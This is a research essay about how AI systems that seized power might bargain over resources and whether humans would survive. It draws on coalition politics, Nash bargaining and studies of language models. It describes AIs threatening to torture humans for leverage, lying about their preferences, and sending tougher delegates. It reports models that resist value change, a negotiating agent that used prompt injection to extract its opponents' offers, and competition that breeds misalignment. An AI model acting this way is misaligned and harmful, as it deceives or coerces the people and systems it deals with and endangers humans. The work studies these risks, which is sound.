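Some of this moderation may come from the difficulty of the game. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) reports another three-player experiment, in which outcomes became more equal as bargaining became more complex. In the paper's theoretical model, as a proposer becomes less sure how others will reason, the best offer approaches an equal split with one partner, and the third player still gets nothing. Highly capable AIs might find the game simple, and would then have less reason to split equally.

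Requiring every party to agree would prevent exclusion, but it can also prevent agreement. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 play the representatives of all three groups in 12 games where their interests conflicted, with two trials of each game under majority rule and two under unanimity. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 final offers passed, and all 15 left at least one group worse off than no deal would have. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both made all three groups better off.

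The veto failed to produce deals because the proposer kept offering plans that left some group worse off than no deal. In one game with a different model, Qwen3-Next-80B, the groups would get 41, 42 and 42 points without a deal. The second representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The proposer offered 77, 33 and 71, the second representative voted no, and the groups got their no-deal points. Across 60 such games, only six ended in a deal that helped everyone. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups each plan would benefit, the number rose to 31. Failing to agree lost the groups a few points in these games, but outside them it could lead to war between AIs.

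### Gamson's law

Political scientists have mostly studied how parties divide ministries once they have agreed to govern together. Gamson's law holds that each party in a coalition government receives ministries in proportion to the seats it contributes. The sociologist William Gamson proposed the idea in 1961 as part of a general theory of coalitions. In the same theory, he predicted that whoever forms a coalition will choose the partners that demand the smallest share while still giving it a majority.

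The German cabinet of December 2021 shows how closely the law can fit. Three parties with a combined 416 seats formed a government under Olaf Scholz, with 17 cabinet posts including the chancellorship.

| Party | Seats | Share of coalition's seats | Posts in exact proportion | Actual posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 206 | 49.5% | 8.4 | 8 |
| Greens | 118 | 28.4% | 4.8 | 5 |
| Free Democrats | 92 | 22.1% | 3.8 | 4 |

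Ministries can't be divided, so proportional shares have to be rounded. Rasch, Forum and Bucur (2023), who studied 30 parliamentary democracies between 1945 and 2014, compare cabinets with the results of the Sainte-Laguë method, a formula that some countries use to turn votes into seats. In this case, the method rounds each figure to the nearest whole number, which gives exactly the posts that the parties received. All three parties were needed for a majority, so if only the power to deny the others a government had counted, each would have had an equal claim to between five and six posts.

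Martin and Vanberg (2026), in *Refining Gamson*, credit Browne and Franklin (1973) with the first systematic test on real governments. Browne and Franklin, and later Warwick and Druckman (2006), found that parties received ministries nearly in proportion to their seats, but that small parties got slightly more than their share. Martin and Vanberg's data cover 910 parties in 308 governments across 16 democracies. By the usual method, a party's share of ministries is about 0.07 plus 0.80 times its share of the coalition's seats, which accounts for roughly 90% of the variation. A party with a tenth of the coalition's seats would get about 15% of the ministries.

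The formula's shares should add up to 100%, but in a two-party coalition they add up to only 94%. Martin and Vanberg therefore use a method that compares the ratios between parties, and find a weaker link. On average, when a party's seat share grows by 4%, its share of ministries grows by only about 3%. In a two-party coalition, their estimate implies that a party with 10% of the seats gets about 17% of the ministries, and a party with 1% gets nearly 4%. The link varies widely between governments, and was significantly weaker than the old estimate in 148 of the 308 and significantly stronger in 17.

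A bonus like this could matter a lot to a weak AI. If the same curve held for an AI with one ten-thousandth of the power, that AI would get about 14 times its proportional share. With proportional caring and f a thousand times c, this would be enough to save humans, whereas an exactly proportional share would not. But no cabinet contains a party that small. Part of the bonus may also exist only because ministries are indivisible, so the smallest partner gets a whole one or none, a problem that AIs dividing galaxies would not have.

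Gamson's law also doesn't cover parties that never enter the government. Cutler and colleagues (2016), in *Cabinet formation and portfolio distribution in European multi party systems*, modelled entry into government and the division of portfolios together. Bargaining theory helped them predict which parties entered, and those parties divided the portfolios proportionally. If AIs behaved similarly, B could expect roughly its proportional share once it was in the deal, but the law doesn't guarantee that it would be included.

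Chaisty and Power (2024), in *Gamson going global?*, examined 97 countries from 1966 to 2019 and found that the law is less reliable outside postwar Western Europe, where researchers first found it. Under pure presidential systems, the party that forms the government takes far more than its share. One likely reason is that a president stays in office even if coalition partners leave, so the partners have less to bargain with.

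Laboratory results suggest that parties in real governments may also bargain differently from how Gamson's law describes, even though the law closely fits the shares they receive. When Fréchette and colleagues gave three players 45, 45 and 9 votes, the law predicted that a 45-vote proposer would take 83% and leave 17% to a 9-vote partner. Experienced proposers with 45 votes took about 57% when they formed a two-player coalition. Their votes gave them hardly any advantage over proposers in a version with equal votes, because any two players made a majority in both.

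Fréchette and colleagues analysed their results from the turn-taking game as if they had come from real cabinets. They included a version most favourable to Gamson's law, in which a player with two votes kept only half of what those votes won, as if sharing it with a colleague. Experienced players with one vote still averaged 46% in two-player coalitions, where the law predicts a third. Yet the usual analysis made the division look fairly proportional, with a slope of 0.58. When the researchers also tested the prediction about which partners a proposer would choose, the slope fell to 0.16. Data from real governments may therefore look proportional even where the parties did not bargain over seats. However, political parties have long-standing customs about fair division, which students who meet for an afternoon lack.

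Proportional division could also have a practical purpose. *The Logic of Gamson's Law* gives the example of parties that ally before an election. They have a reason to agree on the division in advance, because how hard each party campaigns depends on what it expects to receive afterwards. AIs that had to pool their efforts before controlling anything might do the same. If they already controlled everything, as A and B do in the opening example, they would have no such effort to reward.

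### Whether small partners get the policies they want

Ministries are an imperfect measure of what matters for human survival. They are like the resources that A and B divide, because one party's gain is another's loss. B's wish that humans live is more like a policy, which the whole government either adopts or doesn't.

Counting ministries can mislead even as a measure of power. Democratic Audit's *In coalitions, parties tend to receive their proportional share of ministries* (2016) describes a small French party whose second ministry added twice its fair share by number but had negligible importance. Governments sometimes create unimportant posts just to have more jobs to offer. By contrast, one of the Free Democrats' four posts in the German cabinet was the finance ministry, which gave them influence over every other minister's budget.

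Albarello tested whether parties' influence on policy follows their share of seats, as their share of ministries does. For 107 coalition governments in nine Western European countries between 1945 and 1998, he placed each party's manifesto and each government's declared programme on the same left–right scale. He then estimated how strongly each party had pulled the programme towards its own position. In his formula, a party's pull depends on its seat share raised to a power. If the power is 1, influence is proportional to seats, and if it is 0, all partners have equal influence.

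His basic estimate was 0.13, and he could rule out 1 but not 0. In a coalition where one party has 80% of the seats and the other has 20%, an estimate of 0.13 gives the smaller party about 46% of the influence, far more than the share of ministries it would get under Gamson's law.

Leading the negotiations mattered more than size. Albarello gives the example of two equally large parties, one at the centre of parliament and one 20 points to its left. The central party has a weight of 0.21 if the left party leads and 0.86 if the central party leads, a difference that moves the government's programme 13 points towards the centre. The largest party led in 90 of the 107 governments, so the effect of leading is hard to separate from that of size. But the result fits the Baron-Ferejohn idea that the proposer has an advantage, even though studies of how ministries are divided in Western Europe tend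 to find that large parties get slightly less than their share.

Declared programmes only state intentions, so Albarello also looked at which election promises governments kept, using data on 32 parties collected by Robert Thomson and colleagues. If influence were proportional, a party with ten percentage points more of the seats would account for ten points more of the promises the coalition kept. The actual difference was about five points. After he controlled for which party led the government, seats had no clear effect. The data probably understate what small parties achieved, because when several partners made the same promise, only the largest was credited.

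None of these figures shows whether small parties get what they care about most. A left–right scale combines dozens of subjects, and a count of pledges gives a minor tax rule the same weight as a party's main campaign promise. A small party could fulfil half its pledges but not the most important one, or fulfil that one and few others.

A single case can at least show that a small partner sometimes gets its way against larger ones. In 2021 Germany's Social Democrats and Greens both campaigned for a general speed limit of 130 kilometres per hour on motorways. The Free Democrats opposed it, and the coalition agreement ruled it out, although they held only 22% of the coalition's seats. The issue mattered more to them than to their partners. The concession took little from anyone's main programme and required nobody to do anything new. B's wish has both of these features, because keeping humans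 alive takes very little from A and preserves something that already exists.

### Where the comparison with AIs fails

The Free Democrats could insist on this because their coalition partners needed them. They also had voters to answer to, and they could leave the government. All three mattered again in November 2024, when Scholz dismissed their finance minister in a dispute over the budget. The party left the government, which lost its majority, and Germany held an early election in February 2025. The Free Democrats won less than 5% of the vote and lost all their seats.

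Some small parties expect voters to punish them for governing, which makes opposition more attractive. The political scientist Shane Martin argues that these parties demand more cabinet seats before they will join a government. AIs have no voters, so B would have no comparable reason to ask for more than its chance of winning justified, and A would not have to worry that taking everything it could get today would hurt it at the next election.

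Falcó-Gimeno and Indridason (2013) argue that how proportionally parties divide ministries depends partly on how uncertain and complex the negotiations are. Party leaders have to reach a deal within weeks or months, often without knowing what their rivals would accept. If AIs could calculate each other's alternatives to a deal precisely, a convenient rule such as proportionality might have less appeal, and small differences in bargaining position might affect the outcome more.

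The ability to leave protects a coalition partner only while it still has something to withdraw. Similarly, B can stop a gradual merger partway, but not after B has shut down. By then A has shut down too, so A cannot reopen the agreement or dismiss B's representative. If the two AIs built the successor correctly, B's weight stays at whatever they agreed, whereas a coalition party can lose its influence suddenly.

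An AI could also stay outside the merger and support it in return for promises. Some political parties make a similar deal when they vote for a government without taking any ministries. Albarello found no clear evidence that such parties influence policy, but his estimates are too imprecise to rule out that they have as much influence as a party in the cabinet.

Equal influence is unlikely to carry over from coalition parties to AIs because it depends on a veto. If a small party refuses to join a coalition, a larger one may be unable to form a government, and being needed then matters more than the number of seats. If B refuses, A still has a 90% chance of winning everything. Ignoring the damage from war, A would therefore reject any deal that gave both AIs half the weight. A is more like a president who can govern without partners than a prime minister who needs them to stay in office. B's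 refusal would matter more if several AIs were so evenly matched that none could win without B's help, but B would then also risk the others forming a majority with someone else.

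## Caring about humans as a weakness in bargaining

A coalition party that badly wants one policy may have to give up others to get it. An AI that cares slightly about humans could face the same problem, because its partner can demand something in return for sparing them. Suppose again that a paperclip AI with 60% of the power and a thumbtack AI with 40% divide all resources under Nash's rule, and that fighting would leave both with nothing. Only the thumbtack AI cares about humans. To make the effects easy to see, suppose it would give up as much as 0.01 of all resources (h) to keep them alive, which takes 0.001 (c).

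### Who gets the benefit of saving humans

If neither AI cared about humans, the paperclip AI would get 0.6 and the thumbtack AI would get 0.4. Suppose that humans will die if the talks fail. A deal that spares them leaves 0.999 for paperclips and thumbtacks, and the thumbtack AI values human survival at another 0.01, so the AIs divide a total utility of 1.009. The paperclip AI takes 60% of this, or 0.6054, all in paperclips. The thumbtack AI takes 0.4036, but 0.01 of that is human survival, so it gets only 0.3936 in thumbtacks.

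The thumbtack AI has given up 0.0064 in thumbtacks. Humans use 0.001 of this, and the other 0.0054 goes to the paperclip AI. The thumbtack AI is still 0.0036 better off than in a 60–40 deal without humans. Saving humans produces a surplus of h − c, or 0.009, which Nash's rule divides 60–40 like everything else.

The AIs could divide this surplus differently. If each insists on at least what it would get in a 60–40 deal without humans, the paperclip AI could end up with anything from 0.6 to 0.609. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) distinguished this part of bargaining, where one side's gain is the other's loss, from the search for deals that help both. He pointed out that at any point in such a range, at least one side would have accepted less, and the other side knows it. Humans survive at every point in the range, so they only need the AIs to reach a deal.

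Suppose instead that humans would survive if the talks failed, perhaps because they live in shelters that a war would not reach. The thumbtack AI then gets its 0.01 with or without a deal, so the paperclip AI cannot demand anything in return for it. The AIs divide the remaining 0.999, which gives them 0.5994 and 0.3996. Both now contribute to keeping humans alive, because the thumbtack AI would demand compensation for any deal that killed them.

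The weakness therefore depends on the disagreement point, which is what happens if the talks fail. Caring about humans makes the thumbtack AI give up much more only if humans would then be in danger. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether groups with different values could reach a good future by trading, likewise notes that the result of bargaining depends sensitively on what would happen without an agreement. For example, if a war would leave its winner with everything intact, the thumbtack AI would have a 40% chance of saving humans itself, and the paperclip AI's share would rise only to about 0.603.

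The thumbtack AI could improve its position by moving humans to safety before the talks begin. This would gain it another 0.006 in thumbtacks, or 0.6 times h. With the opening example's h of one millionth, the gain would be about 6,000 times the tenth of a billionth that shelters might take. The paperclip AI, by contrast, has an incentive to keep humans within reach of its weapons.

### Payment, exploitation and threats

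The thumbtack AI could lose resources in three ways because of its preference for humans. First, it could give up the 0.001 that humans use, which gets it what it wants. Second, the paperclip AI could exploit the preference by demanding more than 0.001, knowing that the thumbtack AI would rather give up more than let humans die. Third, the paperclip AI could threaten it by preparing to harm humans in order to get resources in exchange for stopping.

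Exploitation and threats can look alike, since in both cases humans die if the thumbtack AI makes no concessions. They differ in what the paperclip AI would do if it knew that nobody would ever concede anything to save humans. If it would clear the Earth for factories anyway, it is exploiting the thumbtack AI's concern. If it would leave humans alone, it is making a threat, and they are in danger only because the thumbtack AI cares about them.

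In Forethought's example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

A threat against humans is an attempt to move the disagreement point. If humans would otherwise survive a breakdown in bargaining, a believable threat to kill them raises the paperclip AI's share from 0.5994 to 0.6054. The paperclip AI could gain more by threatening something worse than death. For example, the thumbtack AI might value a future in which humans are tortured at −0.05, compared with 0 for one in which they are dead.

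| What happens to humans if the talks fail | Paperclips in the deal | Thumbtacks in the deal | Thumbtack AI's total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| They survive | 0.5994 | 0.3996 | 0.4096 |
| They die | 0.6054 | 0.3936 | 0.4036 |
| The paperclip AI tortures them | 0.6354 | 0.3636 | 0.3736 |

Humans survive unharmed in all three deals. But the threat of torture leaves the thumbtack AI worse off than if humans had never existed, in which case it would have had 0.4.

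An AI with only a slight preference for humans would concede little to a threat to kill them. The paperclip AI gains 0.006 from such a threat and loses about 0.6 if the talks collapse, so the threat is worth making only if it adds less than about one percentage point to the risk of collapse. If h is one millionth, the added risk must be below about one in a million. Threats of torture could be more dangerous, because an AI that would give up only a millionth to keep humans alive might give up far more to prevent their suffering.

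Threats of torture are also harder to believe. Once talks have failed, torturing humans would use resources and bring the paperclip AI nothing. But Schelling argued that a bargainer often gains power by giving up its freedom to back down. A man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. An AI could commit itself this way by showing its rival a program that would carry out the punishment automatically.

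An AI that could harm humans might get a better deal without even stating the threat. In one online discussion of mergers, a participant imagined a paperclip AI with a button that could destroy half of what the other side valued. The participant expected the merged AI to give paperclips more weight because the button existed.

### Hiding the preference

The thumbtack AI could pretend to care less about humans than it does. If it claims an h of 0.002 instead of 0.01, the AIs divide a total utility of 1.001. The paperclip AI gets 0.6006 and the thumbtack AI gets 0.3984 in thumbtacks, 0.0048 more than if it had been honest. Humans survive because the claimed h is still larger than c.

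The lie becomes dangerous if the AIs have underestimated c. Suppose they discover during the talks that keeping humans alive takes 0.003. Because the thumbtack AI claimed an h of 0.002, the efficient deal is to abandon humans, although that AI would have given up 0.01 to save them. It can correct the figure only by admitting that it lied.

Hiding the preference completely works better in a trade or a treaty than in a merger. An AI that keeps its own territory can use 0.001 of its 0.4 for humans without explaining why. In a merger, only the successor is left to protect humans, and the paperclip AI inspects the successor's program. The thumbtack AI could ask for the Earth to stay untouched and give some other reason, but a successor built around that false reason might preserve the planet without protecting the people on it.

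### Refusing to give in to threats

An AI could adopt a policy of never making concessions to prevent harm that its rival would cause only to win those concessions. If the paperclip AI is convinced of this in advance, it has no reason to threaten humans. If it has already bound itself to carry out the threat, both AIs keep their commitments and humans die. Schelling describes a similar deadlock between a buyer and a seller who bargain by letter. Each mails a binding final offer before the other's arrives, and no sale is possible.

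In ordinary life, reputation makes a refusal believable. Schelling notes that an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private driver, because the company has to protect its reputation for the next accident. An AI that will merge once and then shut down has no later negotiations in which its reputation would matter, so it would have to show that the refusal is built into its program.

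The policy must also distinguish threats to kill humans from genuine plans to use Earth in ways that would kill them. If the thumbtack AI refused every deal involving humans, it would also refuse the ordinary trade that would save them, and they would die. The paperclip AI could exploit this distinction by drawing up plans for factories on Earth, so that killing everyone looked like something it would have done anyway.

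An AI that cares slightly about humans might also take risks with their lives that humans would never accept. Suppose the paperclip AI threatens to kill humans and might do so if the thumbtack AI refuses its demand, but the two would still merge on 60–40 terms afterward. The thumbtack AI would lose 0.006 by giving in and about 0.01 if humans died. It would therefore prefer to refuse even if doing so carried up to about a 60% chance of humans dying.

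Tobias Baumann (2018), cited by Forethought, proposed that an AI could deflect threats by adding a surrogate goal to its existing ones, such as keeping a useless metal sphere safe. The AI would respond to threats against the sphere exactly as it would to threats against people. A rival that found the sphere easier to reach would threaten it instead, and nobody would suffer if the rival carried out the threat. This would not protect humans from a rival that wanted to build on their planet rather than extract concessions.

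Forethought says there is little public writing on threats, partly because discussing them might make them more likely. It also doubts that all parties would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats. Parties with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

### Sending a tougher delegate

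The thumbtack AI could get the benefits of understating its preference without lying by building a delegate that really cares less and letting it negotiate. Schelling describes two ways an agent can strengthen the party that sends it. First, the agent may have instructions that nobody can change in time. A buyer who values a house at $20,000 could send an agent authorized to spend at most $16,000 by a board that cannot meet again for months. If the seller would accept $16,000, the buyer saves $4,000. Second, the agent may have interests of its own, as the insurance company does.

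A delegate with an h of 0.002 would get the thumbtack AI the same 0.3984 as the lie did, and humans would survive, but a delegate with an h below 0.001 would let them die. The thumbtack AI therefore wants a delegate that cares about humans just enough to keep them alive, which leaves almost no margin if c turns out to be higher. If the successor gets its goals from the delegate, it will also protect humans only as strongly as the delegate would have.

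Research on environmental treaties shows how delegation can go wrong when several parties care. Buchholz, Haupt and Peters (2005), in *International Environmental Agreements and Strategic Voting*, modelled voters who elect politicians to negotiate with other countries. Voters have a reason to support candidates who are less green than they are. In the extreme case of fully global pollution, the elected politicians ignore the environment and the treaty achieves nothing. When governments could not negotiate, the elected politicians could be greener and the damage lower.

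The same thing could happen to two AIs that both care about humans. Suppose each has an h of 0.0008. Together they would give up as much as 0.0016, which is more than the 0.001 needed. Each sends a delegate with an h of 0.0003, expecting the other to make up the difference. If only one did this, the total would be 0.0011 and humans would survive. Since both do, the total is 0.0006, and the delegates agree to let humans die. Both AIs would have preferred to send honest delegates.

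This result depends on what the parties negotiate about. In some models where governments bargain over a market in emission permits, cooperation still reduces total emissions even though each country sends a tougher delegate. AIs could also agree to inspect each other's original preferences before accepting any delegate, which would remove the advantage of sending one.

### Deleting the preference

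The thumbtack AI could remove its concern for humans and prove to its rival that it had. Schelling considers a buyer who values a house at $20,000, partly because it is near his business. The buyer could move the business and then truthfully tell the seller that the house is worth only $16,000 to him. Schelling points out that this gains the buyer nothing, because he pays less for a house that he now values less.

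Deleting the preference is usually a bad choice for the thumbtack AI for the same reason. An AI deciding whether to change its goals will normally judge the change by its current goals. By those goals, the thumbtack AI gets 0.4036 if it keeps the preference and the paperclip AI exploits it. If it deletes the preference, it gets only 0.4, all from thumbtacks, and humans die. Under Nash's rule, keeping the preference is better whenever h is larger than c, so exploitation alone gives the AI no reason to stop caring about humans.

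The threat of torture could lead the thumbtack AI to stop caring about humans, because giving in would leave it with 0.3736, while deleting the preference would leave it with 0.4. It would also have a reason to do so for their sake, since the paperclip AI would gain nothing by torturing people whom nobody wanted to protect. But humans would still die, because neither AI would then give up 0.001 to keep them alive.

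The thumbtack AI could do better by deleting only the part of its preference that makes torture worse than death and keeping its wish that humans survive. The paperclip AI could then demand no more than it would if humans were simply going to die without a deal. The thumbtack AI would get 0.4036 and humans would live. But a successor built from this edited preference would not object to humans living in misery if some other goal made that useful.

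Deleting the preference for humans could save them if nobody had any use for the resources they needed. Threats would then be the only danger to them, and would stop once neither AI cared about humans. But humans would survive only until one of the AIs, or their successor, found even a trivial reason to remove them.

### Whether toughness spreads

Concern about humans could become rarer even if no AI chooses to care less. If bargainers who care less get better deals, they may grow faster or produce more copies of themselves. Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, modelled a population whose members vary in toughness and meet at random to bargain. When opponents can see how tough someone is, they adjust their behaviour, which can leave the tough bargainer with more. More successful types become more common, and in the kinds of bargaining the paper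 covers, the population ends up moderately tough.

Whether tough bargaining survives can depend on whether the other side can see it. *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (2003) examines the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Evolution eliminates a commitment to reject low offers if the proposer cannot directly observe it. In a two-stage game where both players make demands, tough behaviour survives and can waste almost everything they could have shared. Merging AIs would inspect each other closely, so their toughness would be visible and could benefit them.

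The risk of a breakdown limits how tough a bargainer should be. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) models two players who each choose how tough to be, where more toughness always makes a breakdown more likely. Identical players split the prize equally, while a more risk-averse player gets less. An AI that cares about humans may similarly have more to fear from a breakdown. But if h is one millionth, the AI would lose only about 0.6 millionths of all resources because of this preference in each bargain like the one above, so evolution would remove the preference very slowly.

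Tough bargaining had mixed results in the largest experiment on negotiation between AI agents. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. After a practice round, each agent faced every other agent twice in each exercise. In the final round, the agents haggled over the price of a chair and negotiated rental and employment contracts in which they could concede on one issue to gain on another. The competition produced 180,098 negotiations.

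A language model, GPT-4.5, rated how strongly each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance, on scales from 0 to 100. An agent could be both warm (friendly and trying to understand what the other side needed) and dominant (firm and pressing its own interests).

Vaccaro and colleagues found that, across all negotiations, warm agents earned more and left their counterparts more satisfied, mainly because they reached more deals. Among only the negotiations that ended in agreement, warm agents earned fewer points in the rental and employment negotiations, while dominant agents earned more. Dominant agents also had longer conversations, and long conversations more often ended without a deal.

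For humans who would die if the talks failed, a warm negotiator would be the better representative, even if it gave away more thumbtacks. But in the competition, warmth was a style of negotiating, and no agent had to protect a third party. The comparison also doesn't establish that warmth caused the agents' results, since the people who wrote friendly instructions may have written better ones in other respects. The negotiations do resemble a merger in that each was a single encounter.

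The competition also bears on whether an AI could hide its preference. One of the agents that claimed the most value used prompt injection, slipping instructions into its messages for the other model to obey. It got opponents to reveal the offers they were prepared to make, then used this information against them. It ranked in the bottom 12% for opponent satisfaction. The agent that earned the most points in the contract negotiations prepared at length and kept its reasoning hidden, and its opponents were among the most satisfied. Hiding information helped some agents, but others could not keep it from a determined opponent.

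### Rivalry before any deal

AIs might lose their concern for humans long before they were ready to merge. In an online debate about whether AIs would be slightly kind, one participant imagined AIs building new AIs and competing for resources. Some would care about humans a little more than others, but those best at seizing resources and producing similar successors would multiply. Tiny amounts of caring would be especially likely to disappear. On this account, humans survive only if some early AIs care about them and AIs learn to cooperate before many generations have passed.

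Ryan Greenblatt replied that a patient AI could seek power first and act on its concern for humans afterwards. An AI that spends 1% of its resources on humans in each of 500 rounds of growth ends with about 0.7% as much as a rival that spends nothing on them. A patient AI that cares just as much can behave like the rival until the competition is over, then spend 1% on humans. Competition would therefore favour AIs that behave as if they want power, regardless of what they plan to do with it.

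Under this reply, the preference could survive even if humans do not. If the competition makes the Earth uninhabitable, the patient AI may win only after everyone has died. Greenblatt was fairly optimistic that AIs would learn to coordinate before their industry boiled the oceans. The reply also assumes that caring about humans does not weaken an AI during the contest, but an AI that tries to keep humans alive gives its enemies another target.

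The first participant accepted that patience could substitute for ruthless goals, but expected early AIs to be roughly as short-sighted and inconsistent as people are. Such AIs might use resources to help humans too soon and lose to competitors, or never form a long-term plan. The disagreement is therefore partly about when patient AIs would appear. If they appear after two or three generations, competition will have had little chance to remove small concerns such as caring about humans, but after thousands of generations much less of that concern might remain.

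Coordination could also work against humans. Another participant suggested that in an uncoordinated population, some AIs might keep small concerns because nobody had bothered to remove them. AIs that coordinated well might examine their goals more carefully and discard any they regarded as leftovers.

Diversity can survive competition. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) gives the example of plankton, which have evolved into an enormous variety of kinds even though they compete fiercely in an ocean that offers few obviously separate ways of life. This is evidence that competition among AIs could leave many different kinds of AI. It is weaker evidence that any of them would care about humans, because the diversity of plankton comes from traits that help them survive.

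Competition may also change the behaviour of present-day models. A study by Batu El and James Zou, which Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* discussed in 2025, describes misalignment emerging when language models compete for audiences, as sellers, political candidates and social media influencers do. A model can win by saying what persuades people instead of what is true. A slight preference for humans would face less pressure than honesty does in that setting, if the AI could wait to act on the preference.

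## Whether many AI systems would share the preference

In most of the examples so far, only one AI cares about humans, so human survival depends on that AI's bargaining weight and on whether the others include it in the deal. If most AIs cared about humans, almost any coalition would include some of them. How many would care depends partly on where the preference comes from.

A preference is correlated if most AIs have it because of a common cause, such as learning from the same human writing. It is idiosyncratic if one AI has it by accident, perhaps because its training included an unusual set of stories about people.

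Two AIs can care about humans equally strongly but want different things for them. For example, both might give up a millionth of all resources for humans, but one might want people to live as they choose while the other wants to keep them sedated.

### How small preferences add up

Economists call something a public good if one person can benefit from it without leaving less for others. A street lamp lights the road equally well for one walker or twenty. Human survival is a public good among AIs that care about it, because if one of them keeps humans alive, all the others get what they want too.

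Suppose 100 AIs with different main goals merge into a successor, under a compromise that counts a unit of resources equally whichever main goal it serves. Keeping humans alive uses c units of resources that could have gone to the main goals, but each AI that cares about humans values their survival as much as h units spent on its own main goal. The successor therefore keeps humans alive if the AIs' values of h add up to more than c. The economist Paul Samuelson published the general form of this condition in 1954.

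If each of the 100 AIs values human survival at h = c/50, none of them would save humans on its own, because it would have to give up 50 times what their survival is worth to it. Together they value human survival at 2c, so their successor keeps humans. Each AI gives up c/100 and gets something it values at twice that. If only one of the 100 cares, the total is c/50 and humans die. At this strength of preference, humans survive only if at least 51 of the AIs care about them.

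Correlation can be good or bad for humans, depending on how strong each AI's preference is. Suppose each of the 100 AIs has a 35% chance of caring, the figure Greenblatt gave for AIs caring enough to spend more than one ten-billionth of their resources. If the chances are independent, about 35 will care. If a single common cause determines whether they care, either all of them will or none will. The table gives the chance that the successor keeps humans.

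| What each AI that cares would give up | Independent chances | One common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000c | almost 100% | 35% |
| c/50 | under 0.1% | 35% |

If one AI that cares about humans is enough, humans are better off when the preference arises by chance in each AI independently, because at least one AI will almost certainly have it. A common cause for the preference is better if many AIs have to contribute.

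Like the two AIs that sent tougher delegates, each AI might understate its concern for humans and leave the others to save them. If all 100 AIs have an h of c/50, humans survive if 49 of them pretend not to care, but not if 50 do. AIs that don't merge might also each wait for the others to act.

Small preferences for humans add up only across AIs that want different things for themselves, so a hundred copies of one AI would count as one. If the copies all want thumbtacks, each thumbtack is a public good among them, just as human survival is. Copying the AI multiplies the value of both by 100, so the copies keep humans only if a single copy's h is larger than c.

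Under proportional caring, where h is a fraction f of what an AI owns, having more AIs makes no difference either. An AI that owns everything has an h of f. If 100 AIs own 1% each, each has an h of f/100, and these add up to f. The total depends on how much of the world's resources belongs to AIs that care. If they own half, the total is f/2.

AIs that dislike humans subtract from the total. Suppose 99 AIs each have an h of c/50, but the hundredth would give up c to be rid of humans. The total is then 1.98c − c = 0.98c, which is less than c, so humans die even though 99 of the 100 AIs wanted them to live.

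Disagreement about what to want for humans can have the same result. Suppose all 100 AIs have an h of c/50, but they divide into groups of 34, 33 and 33 that want incompatible things for humans. An outcome that satisfies the largest group is worth only 0.68c, so the successor pursues none of the three. If 60 of the AIs wanted people to live as they choose, that outcome would be worth 1.2c and the successor would choose it.

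### Reasons for and against a common cause

Today's language models share several influences. Developers train them on much of the same human writing, in which people usually treat human life as valuable. Developers also have similar aims for their models. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) identifies 16 classes of values that appear in both Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec, the companies' documents that describe how their models should behave.

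Models can also inherit values from each other. A developer may start from a model that another company has published, or train its own model on another model's answers (distillation). These links are not always public. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's text-unicorn with Writer's Palmyra X V3. When both models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

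Other influences make models less alike. Companies rank the same values differently, and chance affects what each model learns. Even identical training can have different effects on models with different histories. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about how they should behave, then gave them the same alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers want. Models trained on different documents could end up with different values.

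Reflection could also undo a similarity that training had produced. Two AIs that began with the same vague concern for people might interpret it differently, or one might keep it and the other discard it. But reflection can also change many AIs in the same way. If there were a good argument for dropping the concern, every sufficiently capable AI might find it.

A shared training mistake could also leave all the AIs without the concern for humans that their developers intended. The AIs that bargained over the world's resources would have taken power against people's wishes, so something in their training would already have gone wrong.

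### What current models have in common

The best-known evidence that models share values comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They fitted a utility function to each model's answers and compared the functions. More capable models, as measured by a test of general knowledge, had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data is the reason.

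The values they found were not always favourable to humans. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed. But they tended to dislike outcomes in which an AI gained power by force, although some capable models were exceptions.

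Later work found that the broad pattern is stable but the exact exchange rates vary with the setting. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models choose between 50 outcomes in five settings. In one, the models saw only the question. In the others, they were choosing what to put in a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. But for a typical pair of outcomes, a model's exchange rate differed by a factor of about 2.5 between settings.

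Rankings of outcomes involving human lives or the model's own preservation were among the least stable. While working on a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions while working on a video script, and for none in the other three settings.

A variation of 2.5 times would not matter if an AI's h were a thousand times c. But it could change the outcome for the 100 AIs that together value humans at only 2c, especially if they all negotiated in the same setting and that setting lowered every h at once. Nobody has measured h, though. These experiments compare lives with money or with other lives, and a model's answers do not show what share of a galaxy it would give up for people.

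Zhou and Ackerman showed that a model's stated choices do not always guide its actions. Other research they cite found that preferences predicted which charities models recommended and which requests they refused, but did not reliably predict how well the models performed a task.

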